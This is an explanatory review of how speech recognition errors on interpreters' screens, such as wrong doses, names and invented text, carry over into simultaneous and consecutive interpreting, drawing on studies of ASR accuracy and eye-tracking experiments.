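# How speech recognition errors carry over into interpreters' output

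## Interpreting with a live machine transcript

Interpreters traditionally work by ear, with a notepad, a glossary and sometimes a copy of the speech. Some now also have a live transcript, which automatic speech recognition (ASR) software produces while the speaker is talking. The transcript can supply a figure or a name that the interpreter missed, but it can also be wrong. The interpreter then has very little time to choose between what they heard and what they read. If they follow the transcript, they pass the software's mistake on to the listener.

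### Two modes of interpreting

In simultaneous interpreting, the usual mode at conferences, the interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, from a soundproof booth or a computer connected to an online meeting. In consecutive interpreting, the speaker pauses while the interpreter translates the last stretch of speech from memory and notes. Medical consultations mostly use this mode, in short turns between clinician and patient.

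The ear–voice span is the delay between hearing something and saying it in the other language. In simultaneous interpreting, it is typically a few seconds. Interpreters need to hear enough of a clause to understand it, but the longer they wait, the more they have to hold in memory. The speaker sets the pace. Alonso-Bacigalupe (2023) points out in *Joining Forces for Quality Assessment in Simultaneous Interpreting* that interpreters work through short units, often a clause at a time, without knowing how the speech will continue.

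A live transcript lags behind the speaker. *Integrating automatic speech recognition into remote healthcare interpreting* (Tan, Orăsan and Braun, 2025) reports a lag of two to three seconds in a pilot study with four trainee interpreters and scripted medical consultations. With that delay, a simultaneous interpreter who keeps close to the speaker may say a number before it appears on screen, while one who waits for the text lengthens the ear–voice span and has more to remember. A consecutive interpreter has less of a timing problem, because most of the text is there before the interpreting begins. But by then the interpreter can no longer hear the speech and can only check the text against memory and notes.

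### Why numbers, names and terms cause trouble

Interpreting researchers use the term "problem trigger" for an item that interpreters often get wrong, such as a number, name or specialised term. They usually explain these errors with the Effort Models, which the interpreting scholar Daniel Gile developed in the early 1980s. He wanted to account for errors and omissions that weak language skills, missing background knowledge or a badly delivered speech could not easily explain (Gile, 1999).

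The model for simultaneous interpreting has three efforts that compete for one limited supply of attention: listening and comprehension (L), memory (M) and production (P). A fourth, coordination (C), divides attention among them. The interpreter copes as long as

L + M + P + C ≤ the processing capacity available.

When interpreting demands more mental capacity than interpreters have available, they omit information or get it wrong. They often work close to that limit, so a small extra demand can lead to an error, which may appear a phrase or two after the item that caused it.

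Numbers are difficult for interpreters because the surrounding sentence gives little help in recovering them. A listener who misses an adjective can often guess it from the rest of the sentence, but could not guess a missed "fifteen" in "the patient takes fifteen milligrams". Gile (2026), in *The Effort Models*, lists numbers with several different digits and composite names among the triggers, because both require interpreters to switch attention a lot and hold much in working memory. With specialised terms, the interpreter may also not know the equivalent in the other language. Alonso-Bacigalupe notes that the interpreter is sometimes the only non-expert in the room at a technical meeting.

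Conference interpreters have accepted ways of coping with overload, such as dropping an example or giving only the order of magnitude of a series of figures. Interpreters in a clinic mostly cannot do this, because details such as doses must be exact.

Interpreters who use a live transcript must also read, which Gile's model for simultaneous interpreting with a text counts as a fifth effort. Reading takes attention away from listening, but the text stays on screen for a while and so relieves memory, above all for numbers and names. If text and speech disagree, the interpreter must also notice the difference and decide which to believe, and this happens at the items where spare capacity is already smallest. Gile presents his models as a teaching construct. They give reasons to expect both help and harm but do not predict how much of either, so they cannot show whether a transcript helps overall.

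### What appears on the screen

Such software is a kind of computer-assisted interpreting (CAI) tool, which supports a human interpreter before, during or after an assignment. Early CAI tools were mainly glossary programs. Interpreters in the booth had to type a term to look it up, which took up attention during the most demanding part of the job. In *Speech Recognition in the Interpreter Workstation* (2017), Fantinuoli described a prototype that did the lookup automatically. A speech recogniser transcribed the same audio the interpreter heard, and the program searched the transcript for numerals and entries in the interpreter's glossary. Fantinuoli also suggested that consecutive interpreters could translate at sight from a transcript instead of relying on handwritten notes.

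KUDO Interpreter Assist, a commercial tool for remote simultaneous interpreting, works similarly. In *KUDO Interpreter Assist*, Fantinuoli, Marchesini and colleagues (2022) describe how a recogniser first transcribes the speech and a language model then picks out proper names and numbers, along with the numbers' units of measurement. A separate step matches specialised terms against a glossary that the interpreter can edit beforehand. The interpreter's console shows only these items, with translations for the terms. A recognition error can leave an item missing from the display or add one that the speaker never said. Fantinuoli and colleagues argue that the edited glossary lets interpreters "trust blindly" the suggested terms. This is true of a term's translation, but whether the speaker used the term still depends on the recogniser.

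Other displays show more, such as a full transcript that scrolls past like television captions. Ordinary meeting software such as Zoom can produce one. In *Eye-tracking visual attention of professional interpreters during technology-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, Su and Li (2025) studied interpreters who could see both captions in the speaker's language and machine-made subtitles in the target language. One of the four displays that Tan and colleagues compared was a ChatGPT summary of the recogniser's output.

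An error probably looks different in a full transcript, a number shown on its own, and a summary. In a full transcript, the reader may notice a wrong word because the sentence makes no sense. A number has at most a unit beside it, so the reader has less reason to suspect an error, though also less to read. A summary is hard to check against the speech because it no longer follows the speaker's wording, and the language model may have reworded a recognition error so that it sounds plausible or added a mistake of its own.

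### How widely interpreters use these tools

It is unclear what share of interpreters worked with a live transcript in 2025 and 2026, and sources disagree about how widely CAI tools in general are used. Lu and Fantinuoli (2025), in *Machine and Computer-assisted Interpreting*, describe the tools as mainstream and say professional interpreters have adopted them, including some in national and international organisations. They give no usage figure, and Fantinuoli has helped to build such tools. *Evaluating the Acceptance of Computer-Assisted Interpreting Tools Using the Technology Acceptance Model* calls adoption among professionals "relatively limited" and attributes this partly to cognitive load, time pressure, fragmented workflows and usability problems.

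Surveys provide limited evidence of how many interpreters use live transcripts. ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025) had 1,322 respondents, but according to its own summary, voice-related services, including interpreting, are traditionally less represented in its results. CIOL, a British professional body for linguists, has published a call for interpreters, agencies and project managers to report how they use AI and speech recognition. tcworld's *AI is not replacing interpreters* reports that 16.8% of respondents to a 2026 industry survey use AI interpreting, but that figure covers machines that do the interpreting themselves, not transcripts for human interpreters. Counts of specialised tools would also miss interpreters who switch on the captions in a video call.

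Most studies also concern simultaneous conference interpreting, as *Investigating the role of AI-enabled speech recognition in remote public service interpreting* (2026) notes. The paper adds a legal pilot with two professionals and a medical pilot with four trainees.

### Measuring the transcript and the interpretation

The standard measure of a transcript is the word error rate. It compares the recogniser's text with the words actually spoken and counts substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I):

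Word error rate = (S + D + I) / N × 100%, where N is the number of words spoken.

Suppose a doctor says, "Please take fifteen milligrams of this medicine every morning with food, and call the clinic if you feel dizzy afterwards." If the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen" and gets everything else right, it more than triples the dose with one substitution in twenty words, a word error rate of 5%. The rate would be the same if its only mistake were writing "a clinic" for "the clinic", which changes nothing important.

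Word error rate can also make harmless changes look serious. *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling* (Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker, 2017) gives the example of a subtitle that drops "well", "you know" and similar fillers from a rambling sentence. The subtitle is 52% accurate word by word but keeps the full meaning. A low word error rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a transcript is safe to interpret from. That depends on which words are wrong, and recognisers handle some kinds of item better than others.

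To measure what the listener gets, several studies use the NTR score. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker devised it for live subtitles in another language, which a person produces by translating aloud into speech recognition software. The formula is

NTR score = (N − T − R) / N × 100%.

Here N is the number of words in the subtitles, T the weighted sum of translation errors, and R the weighted sum of errors the software made in recognising the translator's voice. Each error receives one of three weights:

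| Severity | Weight | Effect on the audience |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.25 | Some meaning is lost, but the audience can still follow |
| Major | 0.5 | The content of a whole unit of meaning is lost |
| Critical | 1 | The audience receives a false statement that sounds plausible |

A spending cut of 15% that appears as 50% counts as a critical error, because the viewer has no sign that it is wrong. "Halloween" turned into "hell of even" counts only as a major error, because the viewer can see that something has failed. The same distinction matters to an interpreter reading a transcript, who can spot obvious nonsense more easily than a wrong but plausible figure.

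Alonso-Bacigalupe argued for applying the score to simultaneous interpreting, and Tan and colleagues used it for medical dialogue. In spoken interpreting, listeners hear the interpreter directly, without a speech recogniser in between, so under the 2017 definition R does not apply and N becomes the number of words the interpreter says. A mistake in the transcript on the interpreter's screen lowers the score only if it leads to a mistake in the interpretation, which is counted under T.

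A 500-word interpretation with one critical error, two major ones and four minor ones loses 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 points and scores 497/500, or 99.4%. One of the same length with ten wrong doses and no other errors would lose ten points and score 98%, which still meets the threshold for acceptable subtitles. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker guard against such results by asking assessors for an overall judgement, which overrides the percentage when the two conflict, but a study that reports only the percentage lacks this safeguard.

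Scores also vary slightly between assessors. In an early test with ten assessors, scores differed by an average of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Each point represents 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, so the average difference was about 0.12 percentage points. Very small differences between NTR scores therefore deserve little weight.

### Four outcomes of a transcript error

Researchers call an item incongruent when the screen shows something other than what the speaker said. In the dosage example, where the doctor says "fifteen" and the screen shows "fifty", there are four possible outcomes for the interpretation.

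| Outcome | What the interpreter does | What the patient hears |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced error | Renders the text as shown | Fifty milligrams |
| Induced error | Is thrown off by the text without copying it | No dose, or some other wrong one |
| Correction by ear | Reads the text, rejects it and keeps to the speech | Fifteen milligrams |
| Text not looked at | Works from the sound alone | Fifteen milligrams, if the interpreter heard it correctly |

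The pilot by Tan and colleagues contains real cases of both kinds of error. In one reproduced error, the transcript showed a dose of "60 mg" as "60 minutes", and a trainee interpreted it as 60 minutes. Two other cases were induced errors. In one, the word "oedema" was missing from the transcript, and the patient's swelling became "allergies" in the interpretation. In the other, the transcript had a term containing "congestive" wrong, and the interpreter left the term out. These cases show that both kinds of error occur, but a pilot with four participants is too small to establish how often.

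The trainees in that study said they looked at the text only when they were stuck. The professionals in the legal pilot also used the transcript selectively. Many transcript errors therefore have no effect, because the interpreters never read them. But selective reading also means that an interpreter may look at the screen just when they have missed what was said, and an interpreter who did not hear the dose cannot correct "fifty" in the transcript.

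A recording of the interpretation does not always show which outcome occurred. An interpreter who corrects a transcript error by ear says the same words as one who did not look at the transcript, and only eye tracking or the interpreter's own account can distinguish the two. Induced errors are hard to establish because a trainee might have stumbled over "oedema" even without a transcript, so a convincing count needs a comparison with interpreting from sound alone. Reproduced errors are the easiest to identify, at least when the wrong item is so odd that the interpreter is unlikely to have misheard it in the same way. The reproduction rate is the share of all wrong transcript items that interpreters reproduce. A low rate may mean that interpreters checked the text carefully or that they hardly read it. A high rate could result from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output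 despite other evidence that it is wrong, or from interpreters not hearing the item and having only the screen to rely on.

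## What speech recognition gets wrong and how the errors appear on screen

Interpreters can copy errors that the recogniser puts on the screen. Recognisers get most ordinary words right but do worse on many of the items interpreters want help with, because of the way the software turns sound into words.

### From sound to words

A recogniser cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the frequencies in each slice and estimates which speech sounds they fit. Sound alone often leaves several wordings open, because people run words together and some words sound alike. Fantinuoli gives the examples of "cite", "sight" and "site", and of "nitrate" and "night-rate". The software therefore also uses what it has learned about which words are likely. In the classic design, it looks for the word sequence W with the highest value of

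P(X | W) × P(W),

where X is the sound, P(X | W) measures how well the words fit the sound, and P(W) is how likely the words are in that language.

A recogniser can choose a common word over a rare one that fits the sound better. For example, when a speaker mentions Claude Code, a programming tool, "Claude" might fit the sound twice as well as "cloud". But if "cloud" was ten times as likely before the sound was considered, the recogniser favours "cloud" by five to one. In *KeyASRBench*, Wei and Zhao (2026) found "Cloud Code" in the output of three recognisers. In one of their Mandarin examples, the speaker's term for "long-range tasks" sounds the same as "Great Wall tasks", and a recogniser wrote "Great Wall tasks", the more familiar phrase.

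Newer recognisers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, do all this with a single neural network. It produces the text piece by piece, and the probability of each piece depends on the sound and the text so far. Common words still have an advantage because they appeared more often in the network's training data.

### Rare names and terms

Gaido, Negri and Turchi (2022), in *Who Are We Talking About?*, measured how well speech recognition handles people's names in European Parliament speeches. Their English recogniser got 38.5% of the words in names right. The figure was 55.8% for names that occurred at least three times in the training data and 4.6% for rarer names.

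The recogniser got foreign names wrong more often than British ones, and wrote some in an English-sounding form, such as "Youngsen" for "Jensen". British names were more frequent in the training data, so Gaido and colleagues retrained the recogniser with the two groups balanced. The retrained version still got 42.9% of British names right and only 29.1% of the others. The speaker's nationality, which they used as a stand-in for accent, made little difference. Training on several languages raised overall accuracy on names to 46.2%.

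Those models were trained on two research collections that are tiny compared with the 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper, so the percentages are out of date. But rare words are still a problem. *PAREDA* (2026) tested a very small version of Whisper on research discussions among speakers with various accents. The model got technical terms wrong in 35 of 117 appearances (30%), compared with 62 of 966 (6%) for grammatical words such as "the" and "of".

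### Lost digits, wrong magnitudes and wrong units

Numbers are difficult to recognize, although number words are common, because the rest of the sentence gives little help to either the software or a human listener. The choice between "fifteen" and "fifty" therefore depends on a short stretch of sound, and a mistake usually produces another valid number.

Speech recognition can drop or add digits in long numbers. *Auto Review* (2025), which deals with information taken from phone calls, describes reference numbers with a missing or extra zero. The same error in an amount or a dose changes it tenfold, and a dropped "thousand" changes it a thousandfold.

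Speakers also correct themselves. The tests in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) included the line "I was thinking eighteen thousand... no, eighteen thousand five hundred". A display that shows only numbers might list both amounts without the "no" between them.

Speech recognition can also get the figure right but the unit wrong. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "500 micrograms" for "500 mg", which makes the dose a thousand times too small. The "60 minutes" for "60 mg" in the pilot by Tan and colleagues is the same kind of error but much easier to notice.

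Odd formatting is mostly harmless. After recognition, the software formats numbers as words or digits ("seven" or "7"), and systems differ in which they use. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested eleven live dictation systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate*. One spelled out 68% of the numbers that were in digits in the script, while two others turned about 41% of number words into digits. The numbers were right, but "seventeen thousand four hundred" takes longer to read than "17,400", which matters to someone interpreting at the same time.

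### Errors that read fluently

Some errors are obvious. In Wei and Zhao's tests, one recogniser turned the product name "Replit" into "Replids", which is not an English word. Other errors are hard to spot because they read as normal English. *Beyond WER* (Husain, Pandey and Singh, 2026) gives the example of "the break" for "tea break", which fits easily into many sentences. Most wrong numbers are hard to spot for the same reason.

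In *Fit for What Purpose?*, Romero-Fresco and Van Gauwbergen (2025) graded the live captions that Lexi, a commercial captioning program, produced for lessons, talks, interviews and podcasts in English and Spanish.

| Type of error | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Serious: misleading but credible | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Standard: causes confusion or loses information | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| Minor: does not affect comprehension | 89.2% | 88.3% |

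Earlier studies had found about 5% serious and 35% standard errors, so captions seem to have improved, although these figures are shares of all errors and 65% of the English errors concerned punctuation. Misrecognised words caused most of the standard and serious errors. The videos ranged from school lessons to a university lecture on quantum computing, but none was a medical consultation. The share of misleading errors could well be higher in speech full of doses and drug names.

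### Missing words

When a recogniser leaves out a word, the text usually shows no gap. If the missing word is "not", the sentence may still be grammatical but mean the opposite. An interpreter can notice the omission only if they heard the word.

When English was read aloud in quiet conditions, every system that Mansoor and colleagues tested left out between 1.1% and 2.7% of the words. On 16 whispered messages from one speaker, four of the systems left out 26–32% of the words and the others at most 3%. Some transcripts stopped before the end of the message. When 107 other people whispered a set passage, the same four systems left out 7–31%. Whispering differs acoustically from speaking softly, so these figures only suggest that the systems might also miss words from patients with weak voices.

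Language settings concern interpreters more directly. Mansoor and colleagues joined English clips to clips in another language and played the recordings to each system. With only English selected, three systems lost the non-English part in 86–99% of recordings. With both languages selected, they still lost it in 33–46%. If a doctor and patient share a microphone, a wrong setting could therefore remove most of what one of them says.

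### Invented text

Recognisers sometimes output words that nobody said. A network that predicts each piece of text partly from the previous ones can continue a plausible sentence when the audio provides little information. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) gives this way of generating text as one reason Whisper produces such words.

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on recordings from AphasiaBank, a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), the test covered more than 13,000 clips, and 38% of the invented passages were harmful, for example because they added violence. In one example from Koenecke and colleagues, a speaker describes a boy about to take an umbrella, and Whisper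 adds a "terror knife" and several killings.

Later studies mostly used audio without any speech, where all text is invented:

- Whisper's large-v3 model wrote something for 40.3% of inputs in a 2025 test that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) describes. Typical inventions were repeated acknowledgements, phrases from subtitles and applause markers.
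- On a different set of recordings, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.9% for the same model. They reduced this to 27.3% by adjusting the network's internal signals.
- Three other recognisers, Qwen3-ASR, Seed-ASR and FunASR, produced text for 25–29% of noise-only files in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026).

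The results for large-v3 differ so much because they depend heavily on which sounds the researchers chose. None of them can be used to estimate how often invented text would appear in a consultation. An interpreter who hears silence also has good reason to ignore a stray subtitle phrase. Invented text in the middle of real speech is more dangerous, and Koenecke and colleagues found more of it in recordings with long pauses. *Calm-Whisper* argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions of this kind, but an interpreter working live has no time to review the text.

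Developers can place a filter in front of the recogniser to discard audio without speech, but the filter may discard real speech too. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper behind such a filter, the word error rate on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%.

### Text that changes after it appears

Live speech recognition software often shows provisional text and revises it as more sound arrives. While a speaker says "two hundred and fifty thousand", the screen may show 200, then 250, then 250,000. An interpreter who reads the screen too early gets a wrong number that the software is about to correct.

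Fantinuoli's prototype avoided this by using only final text, which added some delay. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, final text arrived 0.3 to 0.8 seconds after the audio ended, depending on the system.

Mansoor et al. and Baumgartner et al. scored only final text, so their error rates do not cover what an interpreter may see before the text is final. The final text may also be less accurate when recognition is live. In the *VoiceCodeBench* tests, one company's recogniser got 91.6% of the important items right from complete recordings, while its live version got 84.0%. The two versions may differ in other ways, so live operation may not explain the whole gap.

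### What glossaries and language models change

Some recognisers accept a list of expected words and give them a higher probability, a method called biasing. This makes the recogniser less likely to mistake a rare name for a common word. Fantinuoli tested this in 2017 with a 421-entry glossary and three English speeches on renewable energy. Importing the glossary's English terms into the recogniser cut the number of wrong terms from 13 out of 119 (10.92%) to 6 (5.04%).

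The recogniser also got all 11 numerals right, but 11 is too few to establish much. A recogniser that gets one number in five wrong on average would still have about a 9% chance of getting all 11 right.

Biasing helps less with numbers, because nobody can list every figure in advance. *OSynth* (2026) found that names, numbers and terms made up about two thirds of the mismatches in its meeting transcripts. Adding a list of workplace jargon recovered some of the names and acronyms but helped less with numbers. Numbers therefore probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors when the glossary is good.

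A biased recogniser may also write a listed word that the speaker did not say, so *Contextual Earnings-22* (2026), a benchmark for specialised vocabulary, counts such insertions as errors. Glossary lookup carries a similar risk. Fantinuoli's program allowed approximate matches, so it could recover "malting" from the mistranscription "moulding", but it also displayed "wave energy" when the speaker had said "save energy". Such an error looks convincing because the term comes from the interpreter's own glossary.

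A language model can also correct the transcript afterwards. *MedSpeak* (2026) combines one with a database of medical terms, their meanings and their pronunciations, to tell apart terms that sound alike. In a comparison in *MedAstra* (2026), *MedSpeak* raised the accuracy of medical terms from 71.6% to 82.4%, and *MedAstra*'s own method reached 89.6%. The remaining errors may be harder to spot, because a language model tends to replace a garbled word with a real one. If it picks the wrong drug, the reader no longer sees a garbled word that would signal the mistake.

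### How often each kind of item is wrong

Most tests report results for names, numbers and terms under different conditions. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) scored three small recognisers against a fixed list of medical terms covering drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. The table lists these results beside those of other tests from 2026.

| Item | Wrong in the transcript | Speech and systems | Source |
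|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and measurements | 6% | Read workplace English, 85 speakers, 19 systems pooled | Baumgartner and colleagues |
| Amounts of money | 13%, 13% and 3% | Spanish at telephone quality, one speaker, three voice agents | Popoca Moran and colleagues |
| Names | 5–19% | Read English, one speaker, eleven live systems | Mansoor and colleagues |
| Names, accented English | 19–23% for two stronger systems, 45–46% for the weakest | Language learners in India, Indonesia and Latin America | Husain and colleagues |
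| Names, products and technical terms | 11–27% | Chinese and English recordings, seven systems | Wei and Zhao |
| Medical terms, consultations | 23–27% | Doctors' speech in 57 mock consultations, small models | Behling |
| Medical terms, accented English | 19–34% | 543 utterances with many drug names, small models | Behling |

Recognisers handle numbers best in clear, read speech. The 13% error rate for amounts of money came from two agents that used the same recogniser, although their overall word error rates were only about 5% and 6%. The third agent, OpenAI's GPT-Live, had error rates of 2.9% on amounts and 1.5% overall, so the choice of system matters a great deal.

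The evidence on names is less clear than the ranges suggest. Mansoor and colleagues used only 183 name words, some as familiar as "Maria", and only one system was clearly worse on names than on other words. Wei and Zhao counted a whole phrase as wrong if one word was wrong, which raises the error rate. In a larger set of clips, which they chose partly for difficulty, transcripts with less than 2% overall error still had 4–8% of the key phrases wrong.

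The error rates for accented speech are high, but Husain and colleagues had no comparison group of native speakers, so the accent may not be the cause. They also took most of their reference transcripts from another AI model. Behling's rates would probably be lower with larger recognisers. They do show that general-purpose models make more errors on medical terms than on other words. On the accented utterances, the small Whisper model had an error rate of 30.8% on medical terms and 23.0% overall.

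Even a low error rate per item can leave errors in many recordings. The best system in the *VoiceCodeBench* tests got 91.8% of the important items right, but each recording contained about five such items, and 31.3% of the recordings had at least one error.

These rates set an upper limit on how many errors interpreters can copy. The share of items passed on as reproduced errors is the share wrong on screen multiplied by the reproduction rate. If 6% of numbers are wrong on screen and an interpreter copies half of those, 3% of all numbers reach the listener as reproduced errors, and if the interpreter copies every one, 6% do. The real limit is lower because the rates in the table also count missing items, which interpreters can't copy. Some rates also count misspelt names like "agatha cristee", which sound right when the interpreter says them aloud.

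## What interpreters do when the screen and the speaker disagree

How many of the recogniser's errors reach the listener depends on whether the interpreter follows the text or the speaker when they differ. In the main experiment on such conflicts, the text on the screen influenced professional interpreters more than the speaker's voice did, although interpreters learn to follow the speaker. Peng, Wang and Chen, in *Multimodal input in computer-assisted simultaneous interpreting*, quote a textbook rule that "authoritative input still arrives through the acoustic channel". The rule makes sense for printed scripts, because speakers may depart from them as they talk.

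### From hearing an item to saying it

Suppose a speaker says "fifteen million" and the transcript shows "50 million". A simultaneous interpreter processes the number in roughly six steps, and the wrong figure can enter at several of them.

1. The interpreter hears the number while still saying the previous phrase in the other language. If their own voice or a noise in the room covers the end of the word, they are unsure of it from the start.
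2. They hold the number in memory until they reach the place for it in their own sentence. The speaker keeps talking, and after a few seconds the interpreter may remember only that it was some number of millions.
3. They look for the number on the screen. This can be quick, because digits stand out among words and people read faster than they listen. Seeber and Amos (2023), in *Capacity, load, and effort in translation, interpreting and bilingualism*, put silent reading at about 240–260 words a minute and comfortable speech at 150–160.
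4. They compare what they read with what they remember. An interpreter who has no clear memory of the sound, or no attention to spare, skips this step and reads out "50 million" without noticing a conflict.
5. If they do notice it, they choose. They can follow the text or the speaker, leave the number out, or say "tens of millions", which is vague but true of both figures.
6. They say the number and monitor their own speech. People check their words both before and after saying them, so an interpreter who has correctly said "fifteen" may then see "50" and change a right number to a wrong one.

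In practice the steps overlap, and an interpreter who is sure of the number can go straight from the second to the last. The listener cannot tell whether the interpreter missed the conflict or noticed it and chose wrongly, but the difference matters for prevention. A warning that the transcript is unreliable could help an interpreter who notices the conflict choose better, but it may do little for one who has no memory of the sound to compare with the text.

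### The experiment with planted mismatches

The main experiment on this question is Chmiel, Janikowski and Lijewska's *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text* (2020). They asked 24 professional conference interpreters to interpret a speech simultaneously while its text was on a screen. At chosen points, a number, name or control word in the text differed from what the interpreters heard. The control words served as a comparison. The researchers tracked the interpreters' eye movements and scored how accurately they rendered these items.

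The interpreters relied more on the text than on the speech, contrary to the professional rule. Mismatched text made their interpretation of the affected items less accurate. Matching text did not measurably improve accuracy on these items, but other experiments have found that it helps, so this result may not hold generally.

Numbers were the most accurate of the three categories in every condition. It would be easy to conclude that interpreters rarely copy wrong numbers, but the result does not show that. The abstract of the study ranks the categories without giving percentages, and it does not define a correct answer for an item with two versions. The definition makes a large difference. Suppose that interpreters meet 100 wrong numbers on the screen, say 60 as shown and 30 as spoken, and leave out 10. The reproduction rate is 60%, but the accuracy could be any of three figures:

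| Answer that counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the number the speaker said | 30% |
| Only the number on the screen | 60% |
| Either number | 90% |

If only the spoken number counts as correct, accuracy limits how many answers can be copied from the screen. When 30% of the answers are correct, at most 70% can be copies of the wrong number. If either number counts, interpreters could copy every wrong number and still score 100%. Chmiel and colleagues found that mismatches lowered accuracy, which suggests that they counted the spoken number, since copying would not otherwise have lowered the score. But omissions could have lowered it under any of the scoring rules, so the inference is not certain.

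Even if only the spoken version counted as correct, numbers could rank first of the three categories with low accuracy. They would still rank first if interpreters got half of the mismatched numbers wrong but did worse on names and control words.

Chmiel and colleagues suggest that interpreters did well with numbers because each number has a simple equivalent in the other language. A wrong number would be just as easy to translate, so an interpreter who reads "fifty million" on the screen when the speaker said "fifteen million" can say it without hesitating.

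### Hearing first and reading later

Another eye-tracking experiment, reported in *When the ear leads the eye* (Seeber, Keller and Hervais-Adelman, 2020), seems at first to contradict the finding that text dominates. When 15 professional interpreters only read along while listening, their eyes tended to be ahead of the speaker's voice, as in ordinary reading, but when they interpreted, their eyes tended to be behind it. The researchers tentatively concluded that interpreters use the text mainly to produce their translation, and less to understand the speech.

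Yang, Li and Lei (2025) measured how far interpreters' eyes lagged behind the speaker. Their study, *Multimodal processing in simultaneous interpreting with text*, is separate from the one of the same title by Chmiel and colleagues. Fifteen professionals and 30 trainees interpreted three short Chinese speeches into English with the matching text on screen. For each word, the researchers recorded when the speaker said it, when the interpreter first looked at it and when the interpreter began to say the English equivalent. They excluded the few words that an interpreter never looked at or never translated.

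| Interpreters and speech rate | From hearing a word to looking at it | From hearing a word to saying it |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, slow | 5.0 s | 5.3 s |
| Professionals, medium | 5.2 s | 5.2 s |
| Professionals, fast | 3.4 s | 3.5 s |
| Trainees, slow | 7.5 s | 8.3 s |
| Trainees, medium | 6.8 s | 6.8 s |
| Trainees, fast | 4.2 s | 3.9 s |

Each text filled a single screen, so the interpreters could have read ahead. On average, they looked at a word several seconds after hearing it and within a second of saying it. In the fast speech, they began to say words slightly before looking at them. Yang and colleagues also summarise a 2022 experiment by Zou, Carl and Feng with nine professionals, who looked at a word about 4.4 seconds after hearing it and said it about 2.2 seconds after looking. In both experiments, interpreters usually heard a word, then looked at it, then said it.

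This order is compatible with what Chmiel and colleagues found. The timing studies measured when interpreters look at a word, whereas the planted mismatches tested whether the spoken or the written version has more influence on what they say. An interpreter can hear "fifteen" first and still say "fifty". The order may even favour the text, because when the interpreter starts to speak, the sound is three to five seconds old and other speech has followed it, while the text is still in view. The timing studies did not test conflicting items, so this link is an inference.

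In an extreme case from the experiment by Yang and colleagues, one trainee fell several sentences behind during the slow speech, with a lag of 14.8 seconds, and worked mainly from the text. An interpreter that far behind is almost translating a document at sight, and could hardly check a number against what the speaker said about 15 seconds earlier.

### Possible reasons for following the text

Chmiel and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. One is the Colavita effect, which the psychologist Francis Colavita described in 1974. When people in an experiment have to respond to flashes and tones, and the two come together, they often respond only to the flash, as if they had not heard the tone. A 2018 meta-analysis by Hirst, Cragg and Allen concluded that vision dominates hearing in this way in adults but not in children. If the same thing happens in the booth, interpreters copy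 a wrong item from the screen because what they see displaces what they hear before they make any decision.

The other explanation is that professionals follow the text deliberately to avoid risk. An interpreter who is not quite sure of a spoken figure may consider the written one safer. This is often reasonable when the text is the speaker's own script, because the script shows what the speaker meant to say, and the interpreter may have misheard or the speaker may have misspoken. An interpreter who followed the script can also justify the choice afterwards.

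The timing results fit the Colavita effect poorly, at least in its simple form. In Colavita experiments, the flash and the tone arrive together, but interpreters mostly see a word seconds after hearing it. A faded memory of the sound would lead to the same errors even if vision does not generally dominate hearing. If this explanation is right, interpreters should copy the screen more often the longer they wait, which researchers could test by comparing items with short and long delays.

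Telling interpreters that the text contains errors would test the risk explanation. If they follow the text by choice, they should follow it less after the warning and remember some of the conflicts afterwards. If they never notice the conflicts, the warning should change little.

There is only slight evidence on whether interpreters notice when the screen and the speaker disagree. Yang and colleagues write that interpreters in an experiment by Chmiel and colleagues looked longer at mismatched items, which suggests that the conflict at least slowed them down. But the reference they give is to a different paper by Chmiel, so it is unclear which experiment they mean. Both explanations remain open, and different interpreters may follow the text for different reasons.

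### How much interpreters read and listen

Interpreters can copy a transcript error only if they have read it. Peng and colleagues interviewed student interpreters who had worked with a running transcript and a video of the speaker. Of 29 students, 27 said they had concentrated mainly on the text. Most used the sound to find their place in the text and to keep track of the speaker. Ten of the 27 found it hard to read and listen at once, and one described losing the audio when watching and losing the text when listening. Only two students deliberately put listening first.

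Peng and colleagues take this as confirmation of the Colavita effect. However, their transcript contained no errors, so reading it was a sensible strategy, and the students never had to choose between two versions. The researchers suspect that the perfect match between transcript and speech made the students less watchful. The interviews do show a way of working that would let errors through, because someone who uses the speech only to find the right line is not checking the numbers in that line against what the speaker says.

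Professionals also read a great deal when the text comes from real speech recognition. The 14 interpreters Su and Li tested spent 38.5% of their viewing time on the captions in the speaker's language and 15.5% on the machine-translated subtitles. They also had slides, and the speeches were slow, at about 100 words a minute. In interviews, they stressed that understanding the speaker came first. Most of those who mentioned a preferred display said they read whichever text was in Chinese, their native language. Interpreters who prefer subtitles in the target language could find errors harder to catch, because the translated words don't sound like the speech.

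Su and Li found no link between the time interpreters spent on the captions and the accuracy of their interpretations. This is weak evidence that reading captions is safe. The captions were 98% accurate, so there were few errors to copy. The interpretations scored 7.3 to 7.4 out of 8 on average, which left little room for differences between interpreters, and copying one wrong figure would barely change the score for a whole passage.

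Interpreters look less at a text when they notice it has become unreliable. In *How do trainee interpreters manage cognitive problem triggers in simultaneous interpreting with text*, Ma and Wang tracked the eye movements of 15 trainees who had a script and a video of the speaker. When the speaker departed from the script, the trainees spent less time on it and switched more often between script and video. Most said the departures disrupted them.

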